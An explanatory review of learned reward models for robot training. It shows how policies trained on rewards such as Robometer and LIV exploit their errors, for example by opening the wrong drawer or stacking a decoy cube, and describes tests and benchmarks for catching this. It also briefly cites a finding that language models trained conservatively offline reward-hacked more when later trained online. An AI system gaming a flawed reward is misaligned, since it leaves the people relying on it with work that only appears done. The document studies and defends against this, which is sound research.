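(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 = 0.850.

The easy failures hide the hard ones, and they are also the attempts that training replaces first.

The researchers changed the instruction and rescored the same videos to find out what Robometer had missed. With "pick up the cup", every score fell to nearly zero, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while attempts that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. The scores depended on whether a drawer opened and hardly at all on which one the instruction named, and RoboReward's scores had the same problem.

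### Predicting the effect on a stacking task

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so the researchers could make predictions before training. In their task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack usually replaced a correct one. Wrong stacks therefore had to be compared with correct stacks rather than with all attempts.

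Robometer gave higher scores when the cube was taken from the lower position, whichever cube it was. With the decoy there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Training on Robometer raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the true reward eliminated them. Swapping the two cubes put the target in the favored position, so the rule predicted no increase. Training on Robometer then eliminated the wrong stacks and brought success to 88%. The rule's prediction also held in a third arrangement that mixed near-red and blue decoys.

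In the swapped arrangement, Robometer's rewards favored a position that happened to agree with the instruction, so a policy trained only on that arrangement would have seemed to prove that Robometer can tell the cubes apart.

### LIV under the same pressure

LIV was the only reward in the study learned from human video. Its released model started from pretrained CLIP and was then trained on EPIC-KITCHENS. The researchers used it in the smaller experiment with 24 noise patterns, where it scored how well the last frame matched the instruction. The table shows totals for four stacking runs with a blue decoy.

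| Selector | Correct stacks, of 256 | Wrong stacks, of 256 | Average LIV similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81 | 72 | −0.170 |
| Trained on the true reward | 226 | 17 | −0.177 |
| Trained on LIV | 16 | 177 | −0.163 |

LIV gave its lowest average score to the selectors that succeeded most often and its highest to those that stacked the blue cube most often. Training on LIV produced the behavior it scored highest. The averages span only 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an optimizer responds to the order of the scores, however close they are.

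In the other LIV tests, the reward gave almost no guidance. The same four selectors showed no clear change in either outcome when tested with a near-red decoy. In six drawer runs, wrong-object failures never clearly increased, but the robot didn't learn the task either. Across all 14 combinations of run and decoy, success never rose by more than the margin of error. This fits LIV's earlier record in FrankaKitchen, where it solved about 1% of tasks without robot data. These results don't show how VIP or HOLD would behave, because both compare the scene with a goal picture, which would show the right cube on the block but also the arm.

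### A check and a repair

The rule gives a test that a laboratory can run before training:

1. Let the starting policy attempt the task a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace.

The prediction was right in all nine studies in which *CriticHack* applied it, and the researchers had made seven of the nine predictions before training. The test took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A person can label a real robot's attempts by watching the videos. Robometer's scores for the real starting policy showed the same warning sign, averaging 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall.

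The test covers only failures that the starting policy already makes and that someone has labeled. For example, if the starting policy never parks its gripper above an unfolded cloth, the test cannot show that VIP would reward it for doing so.

For policies that train in a simulator, the researchers found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, they restored every saved state, moved the objects that the instruction doesn't name back to their starting positions, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, so the attempt looked as if nothing had happened. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

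Training on the re-rendered frames brought wrong-object failures back to about the level seen with the true reward, in simulation and on the real arm. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, the robot made no wrong stacks and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training with a simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25. The robot had also nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule gave those no reward.

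The repair can't run on a physical robot, which has no saved state to restore. It also doesn't fix mistakes made with the right object, such as pouring nuts beside the plate.

Another repair is to train a reward on outcome labels. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognize success, using 384 labeled drawer attempts that included some by policies that had already exploited a learned reward. For a different starting policy that had itself trained on learned rewards, using this classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points. Multiplying its output by that of Robometer, the general reward model, raised success by 15.5 points, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. Neither reward increased wrong-object failures.

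### Staying near the demonstrations

Robot researchers have several general defenses that don't depend on knowing the failure in advance. The most common is to keep the policy close to behavior that people have demonstrated. Verghese and Atkeson adopted it because, in early trials, learning usually collapsed once the corrections had pushed the robot far from the demonstrations. Most of their runs with VIP's reward still ended up performing worse than the starting policy.

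*CriticHack* measured how much it helps to keep a policy close to its starting point. In the runs that started from the policy with earlier reward training, 10 of the 40 rounds of training on Robometer raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. After all 40 rounds, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8, so stopping early reduced both the harm and the benefit. Measuring distance didn't help detect the problem either, because policies trained on Robometer and on the true reward ended about equally far from their shared starting point.

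Training on recordings alone is more restrictive. *Grana* (2026) scores each recorded stretch of movement by the discounted sum of its gains in predicted progress, then trains with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the recordings. The reward is again a change in a learned score, so its errors carry over, but the policy cannot find new ones by trial and error.

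*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) fine-tunes only on stretches whose *advantage*, the estimated gain over typical behavior in the same state, exceeds 0.1, because Robometer missed small differences in where a robot placed a marker. This threshold filters out small random errors but would let through a confident mistake, such as a high reward for the wrong drawer.

### Conservative critics and ensembles

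A *critic* is the network that estimates future reward for an action during training. Critics tend to overestimate actions that the robot has rarely tried, and the policy then learns to favor those actions. Verghese and Atkeson took the standard precaution of training two critics and using the lower estimate. If the critics estimate 5 and 9 for an untried movement, training uses 5. But both critics learn from the same reward model. If that model gives a high reward for parking the gripper above a flat cloth, both critics will correctly predict that reward, and even the lower estimate will be too high.

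*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training language models more conservatively offline led to more reward hacking when they later trained online. Nobody has shown the same for robots, though many robot systems also train offline first and practice afterward.

An *ensemble* applies the same caution to the reward model. Researchers train several copies of the model from different random starting points, sometimes on resampled data, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They can then train the policy on the average score minus the standard deviation. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to measure uncertainty in reward models for language models.

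Subtracting the standard deviation of the copies' scores from their average helps more when the copies make different mistakes. In the previous section's example, a model gives an attempt that misses the microwave handle a score of w, the weight it puts on the hand's position instead of the door's angle. If three copies learn weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the reward falls to 0.17. If all three rely on the hand, with weights of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the reward is still 0.86. The hand is the easiest cue in every successful video, so copies trained on the same videos may well all rely on it.

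A single model can also reduce the reward when its estimate is uncertain, as PROGRESSOR does with its entropy penalty. *RARM* (2026) matches the robot's video to one successful demonstration, estimates how far along the demonstration the robot is, and rewards only forward progress that it can locate with confidence. In tests in simulation and on real robots, this worked better than rewarding raw similarity, and removing the confidence requirement made the reward worse. However, a robot that opens the wrong drawer with the right movements could still match the demonstration closely.

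### Refreshing the reward

The remaining defense is to keep training the reward model on the policy's current behavior. PROGRESSOR's push-back does this without labels, but it also lowers the reward for successful attempts. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a similar step to counter undeserved reward for familiar-looking scenes. This correction is not always needed. In PROGRESSOR's tests, the version without push-back still beat every rival method on the drawer and reaching tasks.

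A reward model can learn which attempts deserve a lower score if attempts are labeled as successes or failures. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM, eVTA₀, to estimate the probability that the current attempt will succeed. It learned only from labeled robot attempts, with no human video. At the last step, its training target is the label, 1 or 0. At every earlier step, the target is the next step's estimate from a delayed copy of the model, so information about the outcome spreads back to the start. The reward is this probability minus 1, the same shift that Verghese and Atkeson used to discourage long attempts.

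These estimates depend on the policy that made the attempts. A half-lifted bowl might lead to success 30% of the time for an early policy and 80% for a later one. The team therefore alternated between updating eVTA₀ on new attempts and updating the policy. On real robots, this raised success by 20 to 26 points over the starting policies. It also beat a fixed version of eVTA₀ by 8 to 12 points, even though that version had learned from the same accumulated attempts. Under unfamiliar conditions, the advantage was 15 to 20 points.

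A person can label an attempt as a success or failure in a moment, but finer labels take longer. *SARM2* (2026) has annotators split each attempt into stretches and mark them as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. Labeling about 100 attempts takes two to three hours per task. SARM2 corrects the reward model with these labels only once, using attempts by an early version of the policy, so if later training leads to a new kind of failure, the reward model has no labeled example of it.

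## How can a reward be tested before a policy is trained on it?

The check in *CriticHack* needs a few hundred labeled attempts by the starting policy. Researchers more often use tests that take less work but usually establish less. Zhang and colleagues point out that tests of frame order, numerical accuracy and pairwise ranking each measure a different property. They add that even a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measured progress, because exploration, the policy network and how people reset the scene also affect the result. The tests below start with the ones that establish the least.

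### Smooth curves and hand-written rewards

Ma and colleagues first checked VIP by plotting the embedding distance to the last frame over the course of a video. A good reward should give a curve that falls steadily, so they counted the "bumps", steps on which the distance rises and the reward is negative. On their 50-frame robot recordings, the distance rose on 24% of steps with VIP, 32% with R3M and 44% with CLIP. VIP also had the fewest bumps on Ego4D, although its curves were less smooth there than on the robot recordings. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the Ego4D segments, which often don't show a task from start to finish.

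VIP's rewards also varied less in size than R3M's. VIP gave about 20% more rewards in the smallest positive range and almost no extreme rewards in either direction. Smooth rewards help a planner avoid local minima, but the test shows only that the score changes steadily. A score that counted down by one at each frame would be perfectly smooth, even though a correct reward should change abruptly when a robot drops something.

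Comparing VIP's rewards with the simulator's hand-written ones is more informative because the hand-written rewards don't depend on the video. In the easy version of the simulated kitchen, the two were highly correlated on 8 of the 12 tasks from at least one of the three cameras. The best R² was 0.95, so VIP's reward accounted for 95% of the variance in the hand-written one. The two agreed most closely on trajectories that solved the task.

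On the other four tasks, no camera gave a high correlation, and a robot with a single fixed camera might not have the best of the three views. The hand-written reward also includes the error in the robot's pose and a bonus for approaching the object, so a score that mostly follows the arm would partly agree with it. Comparing VIP's score with the object's position alone would have been a harder test, given how its reward later scored the flat cloth. Ma and colleagues plotted the robot's error and the object's error separately during planning. VIP reduced both on a range of tasks, while several other encoders increased the robot's error on average.

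### A clock that scores perfectly

Judging curves by eye doesn't scale to hundreds of tasks, so Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation in the GVL paper to automate it. For a video of T frames, it is

VOC = rank correlation(predicted scores; 1, 2, …, T).

Value-order correlation compares the order of a model's predicted values with the order of the video frames. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. "Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners" reports it for 1,000 recordings, 20 from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment. The paper's method, GVL, scored clearly higher than LIV, which had learned from human video, whether the goal was given as a sentence or an image.

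Value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's predicted values and the order of the frames, needs no labels. A low VOC on good demonstrations is a reason to reject a reward, but a high VOC is much weaker evidence that the reward is good, because a model can get one without using the images. Suppose that in a four-frame video of someone opening a microwave, the hand slips off the handle in the second frame. An accurate model might score the frames 25, 10, 60 and 100, which gives a VOC of 0.8. A model that ignores the images and outputs 25, 50, 75 and 100 gets a VOC of 1.

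Liang and colleagues ran this control on real videos. A clock that outputs the fraction of the video elapsed had a VOC of 1.000 on successful robot executions, higher than any reward model they tested. The clock gives every attempt the same final score, so its final score doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

Ma and colleagues also use VOC to judge recordings, since a good model should give a low VOC to a video full of repeated attempts. But a low VOC may come from a fault in either the model or the recording, and someone has to watch the video to find out which.

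### Distances between reward functions

Comparing a learned reward with a reference step by step, as in VIP's correlation test, has another weakness. Two rewards can look different and still lead to the same best policy, for instance if one is ten times the other or if they differ by a shaping term. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced *equivalent-policy invariant comparison* (EPIC), which removes such differences before comparing. For a reward R that depends on the current image s and the next image s′, it computes

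C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + E[ γR(s′, X′) − R(s, X′) − γR(X, X′) ],

where X and X′ are images drawn independently from a test set. Any shaping term in R cancels out of this expression. The distance between two rewards is then

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between their corrected versions over the steps in the test set. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale and shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how badly the best policy for one reward can do on the other. No policy has to be trained to compute it.

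The correction removes the shaping part of VIP's reward and leaves (1 − γ) times the score of the next image, minus a constant. EPIC therefore tests whether VIP scores the right scenes highly. Suppose four test steps end in scenes with scores of −10, −8, −9 and −3, and the door is open only in the last. The reference reward is 1 for an open door and 0 otherwise. The correlation between VIP's scores and the reference reward is 0.96, and the EPIC distance is 0.13. Adding a scene with a score of −4, in which the door is shut but the gripper is in its final pose, lowers the correlation to 0.68 and raises the distance to 0.40. Without that scene in the test set, EPIC would have given a good result for a faulty reward.

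The method is hard to apply to camera images. The formula pairs each image with random others, which produces steps in which a door jumps from shut to open. A network that scores transitions was never trained on such steps, so its output for them may be meaningless. Wulfe and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with a *dynamics-aware* distance, DARD, which draws X and X′ from the states that could plausibly follow s and s′. For images, this requires a simulator or a model that predicts video. Both formulas also assume that a reward depends on a single step, so they don't fit models such as TOPReward, which score the whole video so far.

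Even if these problems were solved, EPIC and DARD would still need a true reward to compare against. A real robot doesn't have one, so these distances are useful mainly in simulators, where they can rule out a bad reward before anyone spends robot time on it.

Measuring the reward model's average error is simpler, but a low error doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough error on the test data guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic test sets on which a model has that error and still leads to a bad policy. This happens because training changes what the robot does, and so which errors matter.

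Suppose that 5 of 1,000 test images show a gripper held still above a flat cloth. A reward model scores those five at 1 instead of 0 and scores the rest correctly. Its average error is 0.005, but the policy that maximizes the model's score holds the gripper still and never folds the cloth. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for differing from the initial policy.

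### RRM-Bench-1K

If the average hides rare errors, a test set can include more of the cases in which they occur. Liang and colleagues did this in RRM-Bench-1K, a November 2026 benchmark of 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks. The videos were recorded on a platform that runs learned policies on five kinds of robot, and none of the failures were staged. Annotators listed the conditions for each task and marked when the robot met or lost each one. A program turned these marks into a score over time, called the *task state*. In one video, the robot returns a book to its shelf and then knocks the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, at which point the task state drops to zero.

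The videos are organized into four suites, each of which separates real progress from something that usually accompanies it.

| Suite | Example | What a good reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot makes the watering motion, but the plant gets no water | Scores it below an attempt that watered the plant |
| Wrong object or order | The robot releases a product neatly into the wrong basket | Scores it below a correct placement |
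| Lost achievement | The robot knocks over the shelf that holds the returned book | Lowers the score when the book falls |
| Hidden evidence | A wrist camera faces the front of a drawer while the robot puts something inside | Reports that it can't judge |

To test step-by-step scoring, Liang and colleagues took frames one second apart and checked whether a model's score moved in the same direction as the task state. They counted an unchanged score as a miss. The task state changed on 17,381 steps and fell on 1,702 of them. A model that always answers "rising" would therefore be right 90.2% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

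They used the *F1 score* instead, which combines recall, the share of real falls that a model detects, and precision, the share of its predicted falls that are real. The F1 score is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. A model that always answers "rising" gets an F1 of 0.948 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474.

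The table shows a selection of the 27 evaluators, which include reward models trained mostly on robot data, methods that prompt a general VLM, and general VLMs with a plain prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are general VLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are large fine-tuned models, and VLAC-Cut's training data includes robot failures and recoveries. Kendall's τ measures how well a model's final scores rank whole attempts at the same task.

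| Evaluator | VOC | Macro-F1 | Real falls detected | Predicted falls that were real | τ, whole attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0.474 | 0% | none predicted | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | not applicable | 0.632 | 36% | 33% | not applicable |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.553 | 24% | 74% | 0.695 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.624 | 24% | 70% | 0.646 |
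| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.596 | 27% | 28% | 0.261 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.554 | 26% | 18% | 0.473 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.541 | 47% | 17% | 0.572 |
| RynnValue, smaller version | 0.459 | 0.509 | 51% | 15% | 0.419 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.437 | 50% | 11% | 0.081 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.241 | 4% | 21% | 0.314 |

A general model had the best Macro-F1, but it detected about a third of the falls in progress, and about two thirds of the falls it predicted were wrong. Half of the 18 specialized models that judged a single camera view did worse than always answering "rising". RoboReward's output stayed the same on 73% of the steps because it has only five grades. Most of the other specialized models instead predicted falls too often, and the median one did so on a quarter of the steps on which the task was advancing. A policy trained on such a score is often penalized for advancing the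 task.

About half of the falls (863) come at the end of failed attempts, because the program gives provisional credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. A model that gave no credit for a hopeless grasp is marked wrong on these steps, so the low scores partly reflect the program's convention for giving credit.

The results for particular kinds of fall depend less on this convention. Another 704 falls followed a dropped object or a bad release, and the general VLMs predicted a fall there 10 to 36 percentage points more often than elsewhere. They did so at most 4 points more often after the 54 times the robot put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success unless the model checks the instruction. The specialized models detected wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half.

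The benchmark provides much less evidence about lost achievements, with only 66 cases from seven executions. Robometer detected 55% of them and RoboReward none.

Models ranked whole attempts much better than they scored single steps. In the 28 tasks where attempts differed in how much the robot had completed by the end, the attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Liang and colleagues found that 47% of all executions were full successes, compared with 100% of the tenth that Robometer scored highest. The figure for RoboReward's top tenth was 93%, although RoboReward had detected almost no falls. Whole-attempt scores were still unreliable for some models. Of the 34 failed attempts in the first two suites, VLAC-Cut gave false credit to 50% and TOPReward to 56%, compared with 3% for Flora-Rewarder and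 9% for Robometer.

Hiding the decisive evidence lowered the Macro-F1 of 24 of the 26 evaluators in that comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a successful drawer task a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. Withholding credit for something the model couldn't see is sensible, but a reward of 0.04 gives the policy the same signal as a failure. Extra cameras helped models that accept several images at once.

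Showing the same VLM two frames at a time instead of the whole video also raised or lowered its Macro-F1 by up to 0.17. A published figure applies to one combination of model, prompt and frame rate, so a laboratory has to test the combination it will use.

Liang and colleagues classify VIP and LIV as reward models that measure distance to a goal, but neither is among the 27 evaluators in their benchmark. The benchmark therefore has no result for a reward learned only from human video. Testing one looks feasible because the direction test uses only the sign of a change, which VIP's distance provides given a goal image for each camera, and Liang and colleagues have released a toolbox for adding new models.

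### Errors and recovery

Wang and colleagues published a narrower benchmark, ReSTEP, in October 2026. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of one type of robot doing two logistics tasks: turning parcels so that their labels show, and scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and every frame in which something was going wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

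Because VOC penalizes a model for correctly predicting a drop in progress, Wang and colleagues correlate the scores with a target that falls during errors. In the slipping-hand example, the accurate model that had a VOC of 0.8 now gets 1, and the clock gets 0.8. They also report the average error and two measures of how jerky the scores are.

They compared their own model, REMORA, with SARM after training both on the same targets.

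| Task and model | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Correlation with the error-aware target |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels, REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Parcels, SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles, REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles, SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

On the bottle recordings, SARM ordered the frames better but REMORA had the smaller error, so which one is better depends on the measure. The parcel results show almost nothing about how a model handles mistakes, because only one of the 196 test recordings contains one. The correlation of 0.999 there mainly shows that the model can follow a successful routine. The bottle test is more useful because 25 of its 120 recordings contain mistakes.

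Every recording in ReSTEP ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a reward gives credit for a failed task. The models were also trained only on robot data, from the same two tasks they were tested on. The annotation method could still be useful for human-video rewards, since marking stages and errors doesn't require knowing the robot's actions.

### A test sequence

The harder a policy will optimize the reward, the more of these tests a laboratory needs. Liang and colleagues argue that shaping demands more of a reward than sorting recordings does, because training will push the policy toward cases where the score doesn't fall when the task goes wrong. The sequence of tests below follows that principle. Because of the embodiment gap, all the videos should come from the robot, camera and scene with which the reward will be used.

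1. **For any use, run the controls.** Score about 20 successful recordings and compute VOC next to the clock's perfect 1. Then score them again with the wrong instruction or goal picture. If the scores rise just as well, the reward is responding to motion or time and should be rejected.

2. **For filtering or weighting recordings, rank whole attempts.** Collect successes and failures at the same task and check what share of the failures receives false credit. The number of failures matters. If none of 20 failures gets false credit, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Weighting individual steps also requires looking at the steps with the largest weights, to see whether they are the grasps and pulls that a person would have picked.

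3. **For shaping alongside a success label, or for monitoring a robot, mark the setbacks.** Note the second at which each drop, slip or wrong placement occurs, and compare how often the score falls there with how often it falls while the task is advancing. Report each cause separately, since drops can hide the misses on wrong placements. Repeat with the view partly blocked.

4. **For a reward that a policy will maximize without a success label, look for shortcuts.** Run *CriticHack*'s check on the starting policy's attempts. Then stage failures that this policy doesn't make yet. A person can guide the arm into its final pose above an unfolded cloth, or open the neighboring drawer, and score the result within minutes.

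5. **Apply a small amount of optimization to the attempts already collected.** Draw groups of n attempts at random, keep the one with the highest reward in each group, and count how often the kept attempt is a real success. Repeat with larger n.

The last step can expose a flawed reward that would pass a test using only small groups of attempts. Suppose the reward scores opening the wrong drawer slightly higher than success, and the policy is the invented one from the previous section, with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 attempts raises the success rate to 32%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 lowers it to 9%, and 91% of the picks open the wrong drawer.

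Training can also produce new behavior, so even a reward that passes all five steps should first be tried in a short training run. A person should label each kind of outcome at every checkpoint, and the run should stop if any kind of failure becomes more common along with success.
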